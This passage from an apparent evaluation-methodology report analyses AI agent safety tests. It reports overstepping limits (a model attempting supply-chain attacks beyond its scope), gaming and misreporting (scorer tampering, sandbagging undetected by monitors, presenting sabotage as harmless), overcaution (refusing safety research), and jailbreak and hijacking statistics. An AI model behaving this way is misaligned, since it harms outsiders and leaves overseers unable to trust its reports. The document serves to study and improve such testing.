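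The rates that Dziemian and colleagues report do not establish an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, although they describe them that way. They reason, correctly, that real attackers would know less about the conversation and the tools. But the rates are averages over hundreds of people of mixed ability, and the best of them could succeed more often. In the replay, 2.5 percent of the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, five times its rate in the competition. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning turned off, unlike many agents in use.

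CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions complement fixed tests because models increasingly resist known attacks. It also cites an earlier CAISI evaluation that found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

An earlier Gray Swan competition with AISI, in March and April 2025, was larger. According to Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000, about 3 percent, succeeded. It also reports success rates near 100 percent on a benchmark made from the results. Those rates are much higher because the benchmark uses a selection of attacks that had already worked, while the 3 percent figure covers every attempt, including clumsy ones.

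Gray Swan ran another round of the competition in April 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from that year's first two rounds to test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time on average against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a substantial improvement, but the test used a fixed set of attacks that people had written months before Astra's release and that nobody had adapted to it.

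### From one attempt to a hundred

The figure for 15 attempts is more useful than the figure for one, since few attackers stop after a single failure. If n independent attempts each work with probability p, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 2 percent of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent, chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

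Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 2 percent is an average over two equally common situations, one in which the attack works 4 percent of the time and one in which it never works. After 100 attempts, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in the first situation but never in the second, so the average chance of at least one success is only about 49 percent.

CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The average attack success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100 percent. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time and others hardly ever, and repeating the second kind added few successes. The average also doesn't measure the severity of the attacks, which ranged from sending a harmless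 email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI found the task of running a malicious program especially worrying because it succeeded often and could enable many other attacks.

Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect, making an attacker more likely to succeed over repeated attempts. An attacker with a constant 2 percent chance per attempt would succeed within 20 attempts about a third of the time. If that chance rose by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker would succeed about 92 percent of the time. In the 2026 competition, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts against every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

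The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the threat. A provider can notice a user who keeps probing for forbidden help and suspend the account. An outsider can send the same malicious email to a thousand people, so each person's agent receives it only once and nobody sees a pattern. If the agents all run on the same model, those attempts are far from independent, because an email that fools one agent will probably fool many.

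One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests allows repeated attempts by attacker models that adapt during a conversation. OpenAI reports the results by the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes at n attempts only if it resists all n.

### Six hours with GPT-5.5

The number of attempts is a poor measure of human experts' effort, since they may spend most of their time thinking about what to try next. AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards measured effort in hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, which took six hours of expert work to develop and drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agent tasks.

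The result would be hard to use without knowing that the jailbreak took six hours to find. Had AISI stopped after one hour, it might have reported that it found no universal jailbreak, even though the safeguards were the same. Needing six hours of a specialist's time may put off a casual user, but a criminal group could easily arrange it. The six hours also cover only finding the jailbreak. Anyone who learns of a working one can reuse it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

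OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration fault in the version it gave AISI prevented the institute from checking the final one. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI later modified. OpenAI also reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside red-teamers had found and verified, but this doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to find a new jailbreak.

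OpenAI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, with its automated search and more than a month of red-teaming by four private organisations, and fixed the problems they found. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

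AISI could read the safeguard monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal would not have this access and would probably have needed longer. The result should therefore include the testers' level of access as well as the hours they spent.

### When nobody gets in

Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden help without badly weakening the model. They had more access than ordinary users, including feedback on which layer had blocked them. Yet OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The two efforts may have used different standards, but their different results show why a failed search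 is weak evidence of safety. Attackers may fail because the defence is strong or because they lack time, luck or the right idea.

If n independent attacks of the same kind all fail, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that the success rate for such attacks is below about 3/n. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI assistant failed. If those attempts were independent, the success rate was probably below 0.05 percent. Even at 0.05 percent, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The limit also applies only to attackers like those who took part, and Willison points out that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

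A failed search supports a much stronger claim if the evaluator states who attacked, how long they worked, what they could see, which safeguards were on and what would have counted as success. Suppose that the experts who broke GPT-5.5 in six hours worked for 60 hours on a later system, with the same access and the same queries, and failed. This would be good evidence that attackers of that skill would need much more effort to break the later system, though it would not show that the system is secure. A developer could then compare that effort with what a criminal group or a hostile state would be willing to put in, and with how quickly its own staff would notice and block a new jailbreak.

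## How do evaluators test what an agent is inclined to do, and does it act differently under test?

An agent can do harm even when its user is honest and no attacker has jailbroken or hijacked it. It might delete a file that is in its way or hide a message it should pass on. Evaluators test for this by giving the agent an ordinary task in which misconduct would help, then counting how often it misbehaves without encouragement.

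### What a missing message can mean

In one of AISI's scenarios, a model sorts messages so that a chief executive sees the important ones. One message recommends discontinuing the model. If the executive never sees it, the model may have suppressed it to protect itself, or it may have misjudged the message's importance. If the executive does see it, the model may have had no inclination to hide it, or it may have been unable to work out what the message implied. The model may also have had no opportunity to hide it, if the scenario was badly built and every message got through whatever the model did.

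Evaluators can separate some of these explanations by changing only one feature of the scenario. Suppose a model hides the message about its own future in 10 percent of runs. If it hides an equally important message about an office move just as often, it is probably bad at sorting messages. If it almost always passes on the office message, the threat to the model seems to affect what it hides.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this method to study cheating in teams of agents. In some of the experiments, agents saw a teammate's cheat labelled as either accepted or rejected, and only the label changed. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled accepted, but most also copied one labelled rejected, so seeing the cheat was often enough to make an agent copy it. The agents had rarely cheated when they worked alone, so a test of single agents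 would have underestimated how much they cheat in a team.

### Twelve features of a situation

AISI applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The team built 11 scenarios like the one with the chief executive and picked 12 features that they could change independently in nearly all of them. Six features, which the team calls strategic, affect what a model could gain or risk by misbehaving. They include a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and those of the people it works for, and a hint that someone will review its actions. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to act independently or consult people. The team ran 23 models 628,653 times with randomly chosen settings, and a language model judged each run against a written description of the particular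 misconduct.

To estimate how much each feature matters, the team fitted this equation:

ln(odds of misconduct) = b + c1 + c2 + … + c12

The odds are the chance that the misconduct happens divided by the chance that it does not. The number b is a baseline for the model and scenario, and each c is the effect of the current setting of one feature. A feature that multiplies the odds by 1.5 would raise a 2 percent rate to about 3 percent and a 50 percent rate to 60 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to plain percentages because a rise from 1 to 5 percent is a far bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50 to 54 percent, though both are rises of four percentage points.

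AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that giving a model a goal multiplied the odds of misconduct by roughly 1.5, as did putting that goal in conflict with people's aims. In 92 percent of the cases where either feature had a clear effect, it increased misconduct. Plain instructions mattered about as much, with models misbehaving less when the prompt told them to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, or to consult someone when unsure.

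The team also estimated how much of the behaviour the strategic features explain as a group. They averaged the share of the equation's predictive power that these features provide on their own and the share it loses without them. For most models the result was between 30 and 70 percent. It is hard to say whether that is a lot, since a different choice of 12 features would have produced a different split. The result showed no clear trend with capability, although more capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts over goals.

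AISI's summary of the study overstates the evidence. It says the results support the view that earlier, isolated examples of misconduct partly reflect genuine misalignment. But one of the largest effects came from a scenario in which an assistant has to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models in the study almost always sent the email unless there was a conflict over goals. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending it. The study's rules count this as misconduct, but a cautious human assistant might well have done the same.

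Another result fits poorly with the idea of a scheming model. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference to the models' behavior, although it should matter a great deal to a model that misbehaves to reach a goal. However, the scenarios conveyed this more subtly than they conveyed threats and conflicts, so the models may have missed it.

Another problem for the study was that misconduct is rare. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced none, so the team changed them until some appeared. This can easily create false findings. If evaluators adjust a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the rate of misconduct will probably fall even if the threat didn't cause it, because they adjusted everything else to suit the version with the threat. To avoid this, the team tried out its changes on randomly chosen settings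 and models. That makes comparisons between settings more trustworthy, but the rates are still weak evidence of how often misconduct happens in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to produce it.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, including research on how to control later models. A model could undermine this work by putting subtle faults into monitoring tools or tampering with its successors' training data. In November 2025, UK AISI described simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has the chance to do this.

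The institute later expanded the test to 297 scenarios, described in AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The scenarios differ in the research's purpose and method, and in whether it would threaten the tested model's continued operation. The model has to complete a whole task alone, and language models and people then check the transcript for sabotage. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and found no sabotage. The automated graders flagged a few runs, but human reviewers concluded that the graders were wrong.

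Models in AISI's earlier rounds often refused to help with safety research. Refusals weaken the test because a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, so the absence of sabotage in their results is more informative.

AISI also tested what a model does when sabotage is already under way. Another model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and AISI gave this to the tested model as the history of its own task. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued a history that contained reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65 percent of cases, while its reasoning trace showed otherwise. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 5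 to 8 percent.

These rates are weaker evidence of what a model is inclined to do than the clean result, because language models tend to continue in the style of whatever text they receive. A model may continue sabotage it appears to have started even if it would never start any on its own. A model could still encounter sabotage already under way in practice if it takes over a task from another model. AISI also considers it possible, though unproven, that models which continue sabotage are more likely to start it.

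### A hard task and an open internet connection

In the summer of 2026, several models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. AISI then built a simulation to test how readily OpenAI's models would do something similar, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The model must find a hidden flag on a particular machine, and its instructions list the parts of the network it may attack. Most runs begin with a summary of many failed attempts, like the notes an agent keeps when its history becomes too long to process. Internet access appears to be on by accident, which gives the model a way to attack outsiders whose software the target uses.

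A second language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the response to every command, so the agent could not reach any real person or computer. AISI had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off.

GPT-6 Astra went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an open-source project in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. The rates also partly reflect skill, because a less able model may be just as willing to attack but fail before the last stage. AISI therefore also reports how many runs reached each earlier stage.

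The team then added one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," and tested it on the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it. Much of the misconduct therefore seems to have depended on ambiguous instructions, though ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the four attacks attempted with the sentence in place.

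Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of the runs in those ten scenarios, which the two older models never did. Each time, the harness sent a stock reply telling it to proceed using its best judgment. Astra treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning trace that the message was probably automatic. The rates describe Astra working unattended in this kind of harness, which is common in evaluations. They might be much lower with a person answering its questions, since a human supervisor could have said no.

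AISI's results and OpenAI's can both be right, although they appear to conflict. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack a stranger's software, while AISI designed its scenarios to provide one. A model can behave better than its predecessor in everyday work and worse when it is stuck on a difficult task and there is an unexpected way around it.

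### Comparing how often models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test that compares how often agents built on 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

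Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 8.0 percent and 18.6 percent.

Each rate is an average of the rates in the 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8 percent could mean that a model cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or that it cheated rarely in several. The first pattern would point to a specific weakness that a developer might be able to fix, and a company choosing a model for similar work would want to know which scenario it was. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too large to be explained by sampling chance, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 percent, is too small to mean much.

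The definition of cheating also covers different kinds of failure. An agent that tampers with a scorer is deliberately seeking credit it hasn't earned. The agent that deleted the file may have known someone was using it, or may never have checked. Careless agents will therefore score badly on this test even if they have no tendency to deceive.

Deciding whether an agent cheated usually requires a person or another model to read the transcript, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The resulting counts are more reliable, but they don't measure how often agents find other shortcuts. An agent may also suspect that an overly convenient shortcut was planted.

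### Does the agent know that it is being tested?

People often behave better when they know someone is watching, and a model might do the same. Its training data may contain published evaluations and discussions of them, and developers reward it for good behaviour in situations that resemble tests. Evaluators therefore look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test.

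The most direct evidence comes from reasoning traces, in which models sometimes remark that a situation looks artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues could study this only in models whose reasoning they could read consistently, and found such remarks most often in the Claude 4.5 family. Blatant features, such as a threat to shut the model down, at most doubled the odds that a model would mention a test, although the researchers had expected them to arouse the most suspicion. Subtler features, such as whether anyone would review the model's actions, mattered about as much. Evaluators may therefore struggle to predict which details will make a model suspect a test.

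A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what appears in its reasoning trace, and is less likely to include incriminating information. AISI found that its tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about simulation when they analysed whole transcripts, because Astra's reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. AISI had to examine each message separately. A low count of such remarks may therefore mean that the model rarely suspected a test, that it suspected one but did not write that it did, or that the search missed what it wrote.

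OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons in its trace about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work. It calls it "oversight gaming" when the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. If a model reasons that it may be in a test but does the task as usual, that reasoning has not invalidated the result.

Evaluators can also ask a model whether it is being tested. AISI found that all four models in its sabotage study could, when asked, reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use. This shows that the scenarios contain recognisable clues, but not that the models noticed them while working, since the question itself prompts them to look. Asking a model about its own conduct is even less reliable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models in AISI's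 cyber tests rarely admitted to cheating, and models might also falsely deny having noticed a test.

Evaluators can also add or remove a possible clue that the model is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, a method that does not depend on what the model says. One of the 12 features in the AISI study was the label under which a model had to write its reasoning. One option, "scratchpad reasoning", is common in published alignment tests, and researchers had long suspected that models behave differently when they see it. The study found a small effect of this kind in its most capable group of models.

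An agent can find clues in the computer system as well as in the story. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A convincing cover story is therefore of little use if the sandbox reveals who built it. The result does not show that agents look for such information while doing another task, or that they would behave differently if they found it.

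### Good answers from a suspicious model

Evaluation awareness matters for capability tests too, because a model that recognises a test may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, the threat that high scores might lead to restrictions did not lower the model's scores. OpenAI reports that it scored 100 percent on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6 percent on a related task. But its reasoning traces showed signs of evaluation awareness in 52 percent of the samples with the threat and in none of those without it.

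With scores that high, the model must have answered correctly in nearly all the samples, including those in which it gave no sign of suspecting a test.

The 48 percent without such signs may still include samples in which the model recognised the test but did not mention it. The contrast between 52 and 0 percent suggests that the threat, which was meant to give the model a motive, also revealed that this was a test. Apollo therefore could not have seen what GPT-5.5 would do with the motive alone. A model trying to avoid restrictions might not fail easy questions in an obvious sandbagging test, since that would be the surest way to get caught. Deliberate failure would be harder to detect in long agent tasks, which agents often fail for ordinary reasons.

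OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection by pushing it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Astra was able to deliberately do badly in evaluations without getting caught. Since it was following instructions, this is evidence of ability and not inclination. But if Astra did poorly in an evaluation, finding nothing suspicious in its reasoning would be much less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

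Methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, are hard to test because nobody knows for certain whether an ordinary model is holding back. Researchers can get around this with an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that sandbag and another tries to identify them. AISI has used such a game to evaluate ten detection methods. A method that fails in the game is unlikely to work on a model that hides its abilities of its own accord, but one that succeeds might still fail on such a model, because sandbagging that researchers train into a model may leave different traces from sandbagging that arises by itself.

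### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make scenarios more realistic. AISI did this for its Astra simulations after models had spotted flaws in an early version. A language model simulated the outside world, and AISI gave it tools for details it often got wrong, warned it about its usual mistakes, and let it go back and correct a response when the tested model noticed an error. These changes probably helped, but Astra still found genuine errors and sometimes mistook correct details for errors. In one run, a file's digital fingerprint had the correct 64 characters, but Astra counted 63 and took this as a sign that the fingerprint was fake.

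Better simulations cannot remove that kind of suspicion. A model that sees flaws where there are none may also decide that a real system is simulated. Souly and colleagues point out that Anthropic's models had reasoned in similar ways during real incidents. It is therefore also worth measuring how a model behaves when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its environment is simulated.

Evaluators can also build tests from records of real use, as OpenAI did with its internal coding tasks. These records contain untidy detail that invented scenarios lack, so they give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But ordinary work seldom offers a strong temptation to misbehave, and adding one brings back some of the artificiality. Keeping test material private, as Gray Swan does, prevents a model from learning particular scenarios during training, though the model may still recognise the general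 type.

A more ambitious approach is to study the model's internal activity. OpenAI concluded from its work on Astra that developers need ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. In principle, researchers could find patterns in the network that appear when a model recognises a test, suppress them, and run the test again. If misconduct then increased, the model had probably behaved well earlier because it recognised the test. But a pattern that seems to represent "this is a test" might represent something broader, such as fiction or danger, and suppressing it might change the model's behaviour for unrelated reasons. The method also requires access to the network, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

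### Two readings of a clean result

AISI found no sabotage in 297 scenarios. This could be because the models do not sabotage safety research, or because they sometimes would but recognised the scenarios as tests, and the transcripts would look the same either way.

The finding is weaker evidence against the second explanation if the model recognised more of the scenarios as tests. Suppose a model would sabotage 5 percent of the research tasks it believed to be real and none that it recognised as tests. If it recognised none of the 297 scenarios, and the scenarios were independent, the chance of seeing no sabotage would be 0.95^297, or about one in four million. Evaluators could then reject the idea that the model behaves this way. If it recognised 95 percent of the scenarios, the chance of sabotage in any one of them would fall to 0.25 percent. The chance of seeing no sabotage would then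 be about 48 percent, so that result would be little evidence against the idea.

Nobody knows the true share for the models that AISI tested. The models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so the share could be high, and AISI therefore says it cannot rule out the second explanation. The first explanation becomes more plausible if a model keeps behaving well as evaluators remove clues that it is being tested, and if it behaves as well when it seems to believe the stakes are real as when it suspects a test. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a model may suspect a test without revealing it.

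Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse, so a bad result can have two explanations as well. Astra sometimes justified its attacks by saying that the targets were simulated, and it raised this possibility more often than the older OpenAI models did. Some of the increase from 6 to 29 percent may therefore reflect more suspicion rather than more willingness to harm real people. But within a single run, Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and in some runs it attacked a target it had earlier called probably real.

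## How much does the result depend on the harness and the computing budget?

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks may have depended partly on the harness, which answered the model's requests for permission with a stock reply. Capability scores also depend on the harness and on how many tokens the agent may use, so each score applies to a particular combination of model, harness and token budget.

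The harness can make a large difference. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One harness was a simple loop, known as ReAct, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models in the study, gained the most from planning on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the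 harness.

### How a harness keeps a long task going

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The harness normally sends the whole history back at every step, so a long task eventually fills the window. A simple harness then has to stop or drop the oldest material, which may include a password the agent found hours earlier. With compaction, the model instead summarizes the earlier steps, and the harness replaces them with the summary. In AISI's study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the harness did this whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, so a test without it would have understated what the model could do. However, the summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

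A smaller change to how an agent's memory is handled can also affect whether it finishes a task. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave one model 169 software repair tasks with a context window of only about 20,000 tokens. The model completed 43 tasks with the ordinary harness and 72 with a modified version. According to *Harness or Model?* (2026), the modified version shortened older tool results as the window filled. With a wide window, the two versions gave similar results on the same benchmark.

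Agents often fail at first, so results depend partly on whether the harness allows retries. It may repeat a failed command, or let the agent submit another answer after a wrong one. AISI's study allowed up to 999 submissions in a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmission raised the share of questions solved by about 25 percentage points if the harness told the model whether each answer was right, and by about 9 points if it did not. An attacker often gets such feedback, because a stolen password either works or fails, but someone working on an open research question usually doesn't. Even the 9-point gain reflects lenient scoring, since AISI gave credit if any submitted answer was right, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer.

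Tools determine which steps an agent can take, and the connection between the tools and the test can fail without anyone noticing. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a coding harness that scored 19.1 percent when its developers had written only minimal code to connect it to the benchmark, and 73.4 percent with the full connection. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might have attributed it to the model.

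A time limit can also make a model look weak because its harness is slow. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested OpenAI's models on a revised version of Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They used two harnesses, OpenAI's own Codex and an independent one called Terminus-2. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When the team allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower. Slowness would matter to a company with a deadline, but it doesn't show that the model cannot do the tasks.

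### What a larger token budget reveals

The token budget includes everything a model reads as well as everything it writes. If an agent's history is 100,000 tokens long and the harness resends it at each step, 100 steps use 10 million tokens. Even large budgets can therefore run out in the middle of a task.

OpenAI's playbook cites an AISI test on a cyber range in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none of the models could complete the attack.

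AISI compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, and found that a task that takes people ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

AISI estimated that the most capable models had an 80 percent horizon on its short cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is rough because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the set, but the horizon clearly increased with the larger budget.

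The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026 at the lower budget, they would grow about sixfold in a year. If the trend were 60 percent steeper, they would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold. A low budget therefore biases the trend even when it is held constant, because it limits the newest models most.

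The higher budget is probably the better guide to risk, because attackers could easily afford it. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8 percent of the tasks took more than 10 million tokens to solve. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

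An attacker may care more about the cost of a success than about the success rate. If a run costs $10 and 5 percent of runs succeed, each success costs $200 on average, which may be cheap for a criminal. Irregular proposed reporting the cost per success, and OpenAI recommends it too. This cost usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. However, that budget can still be too small for the hardest tasks, so it is a better guide to what attackers can afford than to the most a model can do.

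### Where extra tokens stop helping

A larger budget hardly helped on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that graders score against criteria written by doctors. When AISI raised the limit from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million, the average score rose by 0.3 points. All six models' scores had levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On HealthBench, the models had no tools and nothing to check their advice against.

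Extra computing could still help on HealthBench if the evaluator divided it among separate runs. AISI estimated the effect of splitting the 10 million tokens among ten runs instead of giving them all to one. The estimated chance of getting at least one answer that reached the study's median score rose from 50 to 78 percent, but a patient would benefit only if someone could pick out the good answer.

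AISI's curves also cannot show whether longer runs make results worse. Once a run has produced a correct answer, AISI's main scoring method counts it as a success at every larger budget, so the curve can level off but never fall. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) instead started a new run at each budget. Across five models and four kinds of task, accuracy generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Some of that movement was chance, because an agent may take a different path each time. But AISI also found that models sometimes replaced a good answer on HealthBench with a worse one, which its main scoring method ignores.

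How much a larger token budget improves performance depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on two software benchmarks. Published tests normally use up to 7.3 million tokens, and raising the budget from that level to 10 million added only 1.3 percentage points on one of the two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench.

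A harness that uses more tokens does not necessarily use them well. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench in two harnesses. The model scored 57.8 percent in the first and 52.1 percent in the second, although the second gave it 65 times as many tokens.

### A harness that changes the question

Safety benchmarks usually test a model directly, although many people will use the model inside a harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether a harness changes the scores. It ran six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations.

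One harness was a ReAct loop. In another, one copy of the model answered the question, a second copy criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it. The last, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave each part to a separate call of the model (a "worker"), and used a final call to combine the results.

Models answered safely 75.9 percent of the time when asked directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, a negligible change. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

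Much of that drop seems to have occurred because map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions, which three of the four benchmarks use. Gringras tracked 150 questions through this step. Answer options were visible in 75 of them beforehand, but in only 8 of the 423 pieces of text that reached the workers. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice among options the workers had never seen.

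Gringras then added the options to every worker's instructions and repeated the bias and truthfulness questions with five models. Four models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new instructions also told the workers to consider the options, which may itself have helped, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much of the drop the missing options caused.

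The format of a question can affect the result more than an ordinary harness does. In another experiment, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised measured safety by about 5 points for bias, 6 for truthfulness and 20 for sycophancy. On the sycophancy questions, models resisted the user's opinion 34 percent of the time in multiple-choice form and 53 percent in open-ended form. Part of the difference may come from the grading, since a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Changing a test's question format and grading can therefore make a model appear safer when the model itself has not changed.

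Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points because large effects on individual models cancelled out. It made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better on the same questions.

The critic also cut accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on bias questions that come with a passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose slightly on those where the passage leaves the answer open and the right response is to say so. In a follow-up, Gringras found that strong instructions to look for bias make models more likely to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage settles the matter. A small average change can therefore hide the fact that a harness has made a model much less useful.

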